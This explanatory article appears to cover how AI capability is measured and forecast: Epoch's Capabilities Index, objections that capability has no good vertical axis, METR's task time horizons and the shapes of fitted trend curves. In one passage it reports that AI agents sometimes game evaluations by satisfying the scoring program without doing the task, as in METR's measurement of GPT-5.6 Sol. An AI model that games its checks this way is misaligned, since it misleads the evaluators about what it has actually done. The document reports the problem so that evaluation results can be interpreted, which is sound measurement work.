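The result depends on the slopes. If the hard test's slope were 2, the new model would be 1 unit above the middle one instead of 2. Researchers could not calculate the slopes from these four scores, because five quantities remain unknown even after the zero and the unit are fixed. To estimate the slopes, they need scores from many models that took several of the same tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

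### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turned this method into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the main attempt to put frontier models from several years on one scale. The index currently uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Models score high by doing well on difficult benchmarks, and the calculation estimates each benchmark's difficulty, so nobody at Epoch has to decide which ones are hard. The calculation also does not use models' release dates or the amount of computing power they used. This matters for forecasters because a method that assumed steady progress over time would find it whether or not it had occurred.

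The formula does not fix the unit or the zero. Adding 7 to every capability and every difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 150 is not 15% better than an ECI of 130, just as 23°C is not 15% hotter than 20°C. The index is an interval scale if the formula is right, but it is certainly not a ratio scale.

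GPT-4's value converts to about 125 in the newer units, using the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the strongest setting of GPT-5 as the two fixed points. Epoch has since published the other values below.

| Frontier model | Date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 125 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
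| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 (reported) | 174 | |

Epoch AI published the four values with intervals in a table accompanying its analysis of the trend. Lee reports the value for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the latest value as a record.

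The intervals come from Epoch's switch to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues had looked for the single set of values that fitted the scores best. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty as a reason for the switch. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no interval because Epoch fixed their values, so the uncertainty of every other model is relative to those two. The intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 overlap, and the gap of about 2.5 points between the two models is too small to infer much about the pace of progress in that month.

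### Hazards of linking

Nearly saturated tests are the most obvious danger. The difference between 50% and 51% correct is 0.04 in log-odds, while the difference between 98% and 99% is 0.70, or about 18 times as much. Near the top of the scale, a few questions or a few mistakes in the answer key can therefore change a model's estimated capability a great deal. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 98%. Guessing causes a similar problem at the bottom of the scale, since it can earn a model 25% on four-option questions. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment, are between 10% and 90%.

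It is also difficult to estimate how hard a new benchmark is, because most models score close to zero on it. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A model that does unexpectedly well on one of them may therefore get too much credit.

Ho and colleagues also had fewer than one in five of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The gaps matter little if they are random, but companies may publish only the results that make their models look good. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges this problem and says that Epoch reduces it by running its own evaluations and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad. Another weakness of the outside results, which Ho and colleagues mention, is that the software and instructions given to the models often differ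 between evaluations.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Each benchmark counts as one item, so splitting a 16,000-question benchmark in half would double its weight without adding any information. Ho and colleagues say their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that asks where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the picture benchmark. Adding more programming benchmarks would therefore tend to raise Claude's position.

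Lee found a case in which the choice of benchmarks changed which model led. GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. When Epoch recalculated the scores from software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. On mathematics alone, Astra scored a record 170. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using these domain scores for long-term trends, because Epoch takes the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and recalculates the models' capabilities by the older method.

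Finally, published ECI scores can change later. Epoch estimates all models and benchmarks together, so a new result for one model can shift the score of another that nobody has retested. Converted to the current units, the values that Ho and colleagues published in December 2025 put o1-mini at about 138 and o1 at about 141, a gap of 3 points, but the gap is 6 in Epoch's table from September 2026. Some of this may be due to different model settings, but a forecaster who used that gap to measure progress in late 2024 would get an estimate twice as large from the later table, for the same two models. The 8-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 needs the same caution, because the two figures come from different months. Anyone checking a forecast based on the ECI should save the whole table on the day of the forecast, and later compare models within a single edition.

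### The argument that there is no good vertical axis

Careful work can reduce all of these hazards, but in August 2026 Gregory Lewis made a more fundamental objection, that graphs of AI capability have no good vertical axis at all. He said people want such a graph to show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, or whether a new model was a big or small step. These questions are about the size of differences, so answering them requires at least an interval scale of capability.

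Lewis then separated two steps that people usually treat as one. The first goes from a score to whatever the test measures, such as skill at answering mathematics questions. The second goes from that skill to what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. Even if both links are imprecise, someone who scores higher is probably better, but we can't tell how much better unless both links are almost exact. Lewis gave the example of a footballer's sprint, which we can time on a perfect ratio scale. Speed helps, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

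Lewis next claimed that every existing measure of AI fails at one of these steps. Benchmark scores have floors and ceilings, and even between them a small rise in score could reflect a large rise in capability, or the reverse. Elo-style ratings properly measure the odds of winning, but most useful work isn't a contest. A model that beats another on a programming test 99.9% of the time isn't necessarily a thousand times better at programming. The length of task that a model can complete, measured in human working time, has a true zero, but he doubts that capability is proportional to it.

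He had already made the same complaint about prediction when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed log-perplexity as a common measure for the industry in November 2026. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts each next piece of a text, on average, before the later stages of training that turn it into a useful assistant. It has a natural zero, which would mean perfect prediction. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the ECI puts even the earlier GPT-5 about 25 points above GPT-4. This is probably because most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from the later stages of training, which log-perplexity leaves out. The choice of measure therefore affects whether there seems to have been much progress at all, as well as how fast it seems. Log-perplexity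 scores also depend on how a model divides text into pieces, and Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement.

Lewis objected to the ECI's use of the logistic curve $\sigma$. The distance between models that score 27% and 50% equals the distance between models that score 50% and 73% only because of the curve's shape. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well but would give different distances. He considered this a fairly minor problem in practice. When he replaced the ECI values with the models' ranks, which contain no information about distance, the ranks correlated with the original values at about 0.97 and the graph looked much the same.

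That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a graph of ranks depends on how often companies release models. If a company released a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one, the ranks would rise much more, even though the final model was no better. Lewis suspected that the ECI has a subtler form of the same weakness, because people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks measured ever smaller differences in ability, scores could keep rising at the old rate. Because the formula estimates the slope of each benchmark, it can in principle separate this effect from real progress, but only if all benchmarks follow exactly the same curve once it is shifted and stretched. Lewis noted that real benchmarks follow it only roughly.

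Without that assumption, researchers can use Mokken scaling, which gives only the order of the models. They could instead strengthen the assumption by using benchmarks that all have the same slope. This would allow them to use the Rasch model, in which one unit of capability always means the same change in log-odds. But the resulting interval scale would measure only the ability to answer benchmark questions, and inferring general capability from it would be as uncertain as before. Lewis concluded that researchers can have either an interval scale for the wrong quantity or only a ranking for the right one, and that the ECI lies somewhere in between.

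Schools face a version of this problem when they track children's progress over several years. Examiners link tests for different ages into one scale, much as Epoch links benchmarks. Depending on the method they use, the differences between children seem to shrink or grow with age, and there is little evidence to decide which is right. Examiners typically have hundreds of questions and thousands of children, far more than Epoch has.

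### Replies to the argument

Epoch, by contrast, writes in its FAQ that the ECI "is linear" and that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, though other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. This is a weak reply to Lewis because it restates the assumption he disputes, and nobody has measured impressiveness separately and compared it with the index.

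There is better evidence that the index predicts other results. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation in the scores, so a single capability number is quite informative about how a model will do on a particular test. Ho and colleagues also compared their capability values with the length of the tasks that models could complete. A straight line relating capability to the logarithm of task length, fitted to about 60% of the models, explained 85% of the variation among the rest. Because the two measures were built in different ways, this agreement makes it unlikely that either is arbitrary.

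Lewis replied that both measures could be distorted in the same way at the same time, because both combine older, easier tasks with newer ones that demand more reasoning, and the newer tasks may separate models more sharply. He thought this might explain part of the acceleration that both seem to show in 2024. The agreement also can't settle the main question of which measure is closer to capability itself. If the ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of task length, then steady growth in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in task length.

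The history of temperature measurement is more encouraging. Early thermometers had the same faults as benchmarks. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils, so each worked only over a limited range, and the two liquids expand slightly differently, so the size of a degree differed between them. Physicists eventually got a true scale by improving their theories and instruments together. Lewis made this comparison himself but thought AI researchers had further to go, because they have few fixed points comparable to the freezing and boiling of water, and their measures differ far more than the two thermometers did. A theory of learning might still supply a natural unit one day, so his argument shows only that researchers lack a good scale now.

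A forecaster can still predict a date without a true scale of capability, given a scale on which progress has been regular and a level on that scale that marks the event. Forecasters can test whether the ECI is good enough for this by fitting a curve to the older models, predicting the newer ones, and comparing the result with the same exercise on other scales. In one such test, Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to frontier models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. That is a respectable result for a scale that might have been meaningless, but one year is a short test, and the event that people want to forecast may lie many years beyond the data.

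This reply works better for forecasts about the index than for claims about capability. If Epoch keeps the scale stable, later measurements can clearly confirm or refute the prediction that a model will pass 190 by a certain year. The claim that AI is becoming more capable at a constant rate is much harder to defend. Regulators could easily enforce a limit on capability gains of two ECI points a month, but the limit would have the same weakness. If Epoch replaced the logistic curve with another that fitted the scores equally well, the same series of models might break the limit in different months.

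## The length of task a model can complete

An ECI score has no meaning outside the index, so nobody can tell from a score of 150 what work a model can do. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, instead measures models in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

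The researchers chose length because it predicts success well. According to METR's post of the same title (2025), AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking many actions in a row, often struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skill needed for any single step.

### From timed people to a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, and Kwa and colleagues used 170, mostly in software. The shortest are multiple-choice questions, such as which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds). Mid-length tasks include fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), and longer ones include speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing code for graphics chips (8 hours). The longest take around 30 hours. A program scores every attempt.

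METR then pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and times them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this process for the larger set of 228 tasks that METR has used since January 2026. About four people typically try each task, and its length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in 2 hours and another in 8, it counts as a 4-hour task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

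Each model attempts the same tasks several times, with the same instructions and scoring program. METR fits a logistic curve to the results,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. A stronger model has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls with length. This is close to item response theory, except that the ordinary method infers a task's difficulty from the results, while METR uses the logarithm of human time in its place.

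Suppose that two invented models each make 30 attempts at tasks of five lengths.

| Human time | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, successes out of 30 | 24 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| Model A, odds of success | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Model B, successes out of 30 | 24 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 15 |

Model A's odds of success halve every time the task length doubles, so its results lie exactly on a logistic curve. With $t$ in hours, $\beta$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and $\alpha$ is about 1.39. Model A's 50% horizon is 4 hours, because a 50% chance means log-odds of zero, which the curve reaches when $\log_2 t = \alpha/\beta = 2$. Its 80% horizon is 1 hour, where its odds of success are 4 to 1. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as their 50% horizons.

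Model B's results do not lie exactly on any such curve, so a computer finds the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those results most probable. The best curve crosses 50% at 12 hours and 80% at 36 minutes. Model B's 80% horizon is shorter than model A's, even though model B did at least as well at every length, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. Extra successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve, which lowers its short-task end.

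Real models show the same effect. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon in November 2025, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, below the 32 minutes of an earlier OpenAI model. METR (2026) acknowledged the problem in a note on the measure's limitations and said that the 80% figure had been something of an afterthought. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that the 80% horizons are off by a factor of about ten. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so a curve averaged over easy and hard tasks is flatter than the curve for a typical task, and the 80% horizon depends heavily on which curve is used.

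### What a ten-hour horizon does not mean

Human time is a ratio scale, so it makes sense to say a horizon has doubled. But as Lewis objected in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a model whose horizon has doubled isn't necessarily twice as capable, because the scale measures the tasks rather than the model.

A 10-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person ten hours. METR's calculation doesn't include how long the model takes, which could be much less, so the figure doesn't mean that someone can leave a model alone for ten hours and come back to finished work.

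The person in question is also a competent outsider. METR's testers know the field but not the particular project, and this makes a large difference. When Kwa and colleagues tried models on real changes to METR's own code, they found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. A job that takes a contractor ten hours might therefore take a maintainer somewhere between 33 minutes and two hours. An employer who wants to know how much of an experienced employee's day a model could take over should use the shorter figures. (The tasks are also tidier than most real work, which is a separate problem.)

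In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls a 50% success rate a low bar and points out that the horizons at 80% are much less alarming. He would like to see figures for 95% and 99%. Those would be hard to measure, because a model that fails 1% of the time would fail only about three of 300 varied tasks of one length. And if 2% of the tasks were themselves broken, no model could reach 99% at any length.

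A model at its 50% horizon can usually do some of the tasks and usually can't do the others, rather than having an even chance on every attempt. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated runs of the same model on the same task, and found that 83% of these sets of runs were all successes or all failures. If each run were an independent draw at the fitted probability, about 60% of the sets would be. This makes the model more predictable than a coin toss, but only for someone who can tell the two kinds of task apart in advance.

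The same clustering appears when a model must succeed several times in a row. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an estimate that horizons become about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter if all four runs must succeed. For model A, if all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the runs were independent, the horizon would become 5.3 times shorter, because a 50% chance of four successes requires an 84% chance of each.

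The curve might help a supervisor decide when to check on a model. Ord once suggested that a model might run the same risk of a fatal mistake in each minute that a task would take a human. A 10-hour horizon would then be like a half-life, and the model would have a 50% chance of success on a 10-hour task, 25% on a 20-hour task and 6% on a 40-hour task. Success rates on long tasks turned out to fall more slowly than this, and Ord concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

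Zhao shows that the curve cannot support that conclusion. If the risk of failure were constant within each task but higher in some tasks than in others, the successes on long tasks would come mainly from the safer ones, and the curve would fall just as slowly. Repeated runs can help to distinguish the two explanations. In METR's original data, they are evidence against a declining risk for five frontier models, but only under assumptions that can't be checked with the data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. A horizon is an average over many tasks, and gives little information about when in a long task a model is most likely to fail.

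### The measured values

METR has revised its set of tasks twice. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026), which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Kinniment and others at METR released the next revision on 20 November 2026. In the table, the column for the first set combines figures from Kwa and colleagues with METR values reported by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* and by AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

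| Model | Release | 50% horizon, first set | 50% horizon, later sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min |
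| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 50 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | | about a working week |

However it is measured, the length of task that models can complete has grown from seconds to days in under eight years. But the estimate for any single model is much less certain. GPT-5's estimate rose 56% between the two columns, although the model itself did not change. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance differences between runs.

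*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, which is between three and four doublings. METR gives only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview on the page where it posts new values, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

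In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore had to use different tasks to measure later models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the added tasks as far longer and more open-ended than the originals. The newest value, for GPT-6 Astra, is also the vaguest. Faisal (2026) reports it third-hand in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information. A working week is about 40 hours, but that is only a rough estimate of the model's value.

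### Equal multiples, unequal steps

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 minutes covers the same vertical distance as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Using the logistic curve means assuming that they are also equal steps in difficulty, because its formula treats difficulty as a linear function of $\log_2 t$.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line with a curve fitted to the results, which could take any shape as long as it never fell. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI, a typical half-hour task in this set is hardly more difficult than a typical two-minute one. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks therefore required a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour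 tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their two models on unseen data by repeatedly fitting them to four-fifths of the groups of related tasks and predicting the results on the rest. Both models did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's published 95% intervals.

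GPT-4 entered the flat stretch in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 was just beyond it at the end of 2024, at 40 minutes according to Lee. The tenfold increase in task length between the two models therefore probably overstates how much harder the tasks they could complete had become. Comparing the pace of 2023 and 2024 with that of 2026 in doublings is also misleading, because a doubling represents a different increase in difficulty in each period.

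Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each AI a single ability score. The human times help to estimate this score, but it is not expressed in hours. When they rescaled the scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's published values almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. This partly supports the chart, because METR seems to have measured ability quite well but converted it into slightly wrong numbers of hours. That is reassuring for a forecaster who only wants a regular series to extend, but not for one who has chosen an arrival threshold in hours, because that threshold depends on the conversion.

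The labels matter most when a forecast goes beyond the longest tasks in the set. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one month (167 working hours) from a set whose longest tasks took about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between time and difficulty should continue in a straight line past that point. If difficulty rises little between 30 hours and 300, models will reach a month soon after they reach a week. If it rises steeply, they could reach a month far later than extrapolated, even with no change in the underlying rate of progress.

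The measure also works only if the time a task takes people predicts how hard it is for models. It does so well on METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian note that other researchers found only a weak connection for understanding videos and for a broad range of economically relevant work. An hour on METR's scale is therefore an hour of a certain kind of software task, and it may not correspond to an hour of law or accountancy.

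### How much to trust the human times

METR's calculation treats each task's length as exactly known, although it may be based on the times of two or three people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carries the uncertainty in those times through to the final results.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizon estimates were less certain. Their confidence intervals became 14% wider, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. A model with a published horizon of 10 hours might then have a true horizon of 23 hours, or of a little over 4 hours.

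METR probably underestimates how long tasks take people because it leaves out failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues report 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, of which 286 succeeded, and METR averages only the successful times. If one unusually good engineer finishes a task in two hours while three others give up, METR records it as a two-hour task, though most people would need longer or never finish. When ErnestScribbler took account of the failures, horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

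Errors of this size leave the growth rate unchanged because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, so the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line moves up or down without changing its slope. By the formula for the crossing date, though, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the level shifts a forecast by $\log_2 2.3$, or about 1.2 doubling times.

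This also weakens Witkin's objection, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of its peers. If the testers were unusually fast at tasks of every length, the horizons are wrong but their growth is right. The objection would matter more if the bias varied with task length, which is plausible because METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest testers. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, which would understate the horizons of recent models and make progress look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the necessary data.

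### Too few long tasks

Careful statistics don't help measure a model's time horizon once the model can do most of the tasks. METR (2025) reported in November that the tasks used to estimate the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, and that frontier models could already complete many of them. METR was building longer tasks, but not as fast as the models were improving. Time Horizon 1.1 has 19 software tasks that take a person longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once.

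Lee explains that METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to put an upper limit on its horizon. If the invented model A had succeeded 9 times instead of 6 on the 16-hour tasks, its horizon would have risen from 4 hours to about 4.5. If model B, also invented, had succeeded 18 times instead of 15, its horizon would have risen from 12 hours to about 23, which is longer than any task it was given. Model B's horizon changes so much because its curve is nearly flat near the 50% line, so a slight tilt moves the crossing point a long way.

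Statistical choices also affect the estimates more at this end. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in early 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to the 12 hours that Lee reports, although both figures were calculated from the same model answers.

The scoring of a few runs mattered more than any of this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR measured in June 2026. AI agents sometimes cheat by finding a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. Testers can count such a run as a failure, leave it out, or accept it as a success. METR's result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

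Model B again helps show how one scoring decision can change a horizon by a factor of 24. Suppose that all 18 of its extra successes over model A were cheats. If we count them as failures, model B's results are identical to model A's and its horizon is 4 hours. Its horizon is about 5 hours if we leave those runs out and 12 hours if we count them as successes. So 18 runs out of 150 can triple a model's horizon even when that horizon is within the range of task lengths. The higher figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, 71 and 270 hours, are extrapolated well beyond that range, since no task in the set took a person much more than 30 hours.

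None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a run that ended in cheating as a failure may be too harsh, because cheating is weak evidence of whether the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success rewards skill at fooling the scoring program, which is a real ability but not the one the test is meant to measure. Excluding it assumes that the model was as likely to succeed honestly on those runs as on the others, which is doubtful if models cheat mainly when they are stuck. Anyone comparing two models' horizons needs to check that METR used the same rule for both.

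The obvious remedy is to make longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. The original study used more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours, or about three hours each. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks of at least eight hours. If it wanted the same number of month-long tasks, with four people attempting each at 167 hours per attempt, the attempts would take about 20,700 hours, eight times the original study's total. At $150 an hour, this would cost about $3.1 million, not counting failed attempts or the cost of writing the tasks. Each attempt would also take a month, during which companies might release several new models.

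Having someone estimate how long a task would take is cheaper than timing someone doing it, and Newsroom America reports that the long tasks in the November 2026 update have estimated lengths. This is a reasonable compromise, but it weakens the measure's main attraction. People often misjudge how long a project will take, and if they are wrong by a larger factor for long projects than for short ones, the error will change the slope of the trend as well as its level.

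METR has also tried a measure that doesn't use pass-or-fail tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. The AI would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% increase in speed.

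Six models then tried to improve on a recent record, each with up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored meaningfully above zero. The speedrun has no final answer, so a model can't saturate it as it can a list of tasks. The score also includes the cost of computing, which time horizons leave out. But the figure for the cost of human progress came from interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model, and METR calls it very uncertain. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

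## The shape of the trend

Premise 3 requires the measurements to follow a regular curve, but the shape of that curve can matter as much as the speed of improvement. Most claims about AI progress assume one of these four shapes.

| Shape | Formula | Growth | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $y = a + bt$ | Adds the same amount every year | Gets longer |
| Exponential | $y = a \cdot 2^{t/T}$ | Multiplies by the same factor every year | Always $T$ |
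| Logistic (S-shaped) | $y = \dfrac{L}{1+e^{-(t-m)/w}}$ | Almost exponential at first, fastest at the midpoint $m$, then levels off below the ceiling $L$ | Gets longer, until no doubling is left |
| Hyperbolic | $y = \dfrac{K}{(t_0-t)^k}$ | Speeds up until $y$ becomes infinite at the date $t_0$ | A fixed fraction of the time left until $t_0$ |

A logistic curve is hard to tell from an exponential one until it is well on the way to its ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, it is only 1% below the exponential it started out as, and at 10% it is 10% below. By then the exponential would reach the ceiling in just over three more doublings, but a researcher whose measurements are off by 20% would have no reason to suspect that a ceiling exists.

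### Three curves from 16 hours to 2,000

Suppose that the best model has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when the record will reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. The horizon has to grow by a factor of 125, which takes about 7 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the one before, then $n$ doublings take

$$4 \times \frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

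months, or simply $4n$ months if $r = 1$. At a constant pace, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours after 28 months. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, it takes 21 months, and if each is 10% longer, it takes 38.

When the doublings get shorter, their total length never exceeds 40 months, however many there are, so the horizon becomes infinite at 40 months. The curve is then a hyperbola with $k$ of about 6.6. When the doublings get longer, the horizon still grows without limit, but by a smaller percentage each year, and it stays finite at every date.

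| Horizon in hours after | 0 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% longer | 16 | 44 | 108 | 239 | 490 |
| Constant doubling time | 16 | 45 | 128 | 362 | 1,020 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 16 | 47 | 167 | 817 | 6,600 |

After six months, the three forecasts are only 3 hours apart. After a year, the highest is 55% above the lowest, still a small gap compared with METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, whose upper end is 13 times its lower end. A trend can be estimated more precisely from a series of models than from one, but the forecasts don't differ by a factor of 13 until after two years, and by then the fastest-growing one has already passed 2,000 hours.

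### How the fitting window changes the answer

Even a forecaster who is sure that growth is exponential has to decide which models to include. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three starting years, on both its old and new sets of tasks.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Seven doublings at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 45 months |
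| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 30 months |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 20 months |

The choice of starting year moves the forecast by 25 months, more than the 17 months between the fastest and slowest of the three curves. A long window averages over periods in which companies built models in different ways, while a short one contains few models. The right window depends on whether the conditions of 2019 or those of 2024 are a better guide to the coming years, which can't be determined by a statistical rule.

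The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The doubling time since 2023 was about a fifth shorter on METR's new set of tasks than on the old one, although the models were mostly the same. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by more than half, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The two doubling times since 2019 agree partly because METR reused its old values for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. The recent end of the line also depends on guesses about how long tasks take people, since people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

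*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, estimates that horizons for recent models double about every 3.5 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the old trend of doubling every seven months. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer rapidly increase their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Even so, two years at the faster pace would make horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied.

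The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is longer than January's estimate of 89 days, but METR had changed the tasks again, so the difference is not good evidence that progress slowed. There is little sign yet of a return to a doubling time of seven months, although a line fitted over several years can hide a recent slowdown.

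### Testing for a change of slope

A one-time jump can shorten the doubling time in recent data even if the underlying trend hasn't become steeper. Suppose a score rises by 10 points every year, and in one year a new technique adds an extra 10, so the yearly scores are 0, 10, 30, 40 and 50. The best-fitting straight line rises by 13 points a year. Anyone who extends that line will overestimate later scores by a growing amount, because the jump happened only once and the underlying slope was always 10.

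Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, to distinguish jumps from steeper slopes. It fitted each curve to the models released before a cutoff date, used it to predict the later ones, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the first six months after each cutoff, a criterion chosen in advance. This is a better test than how closely a curve fits the known data, because a flexible curve can follow random bumps that won't recur.

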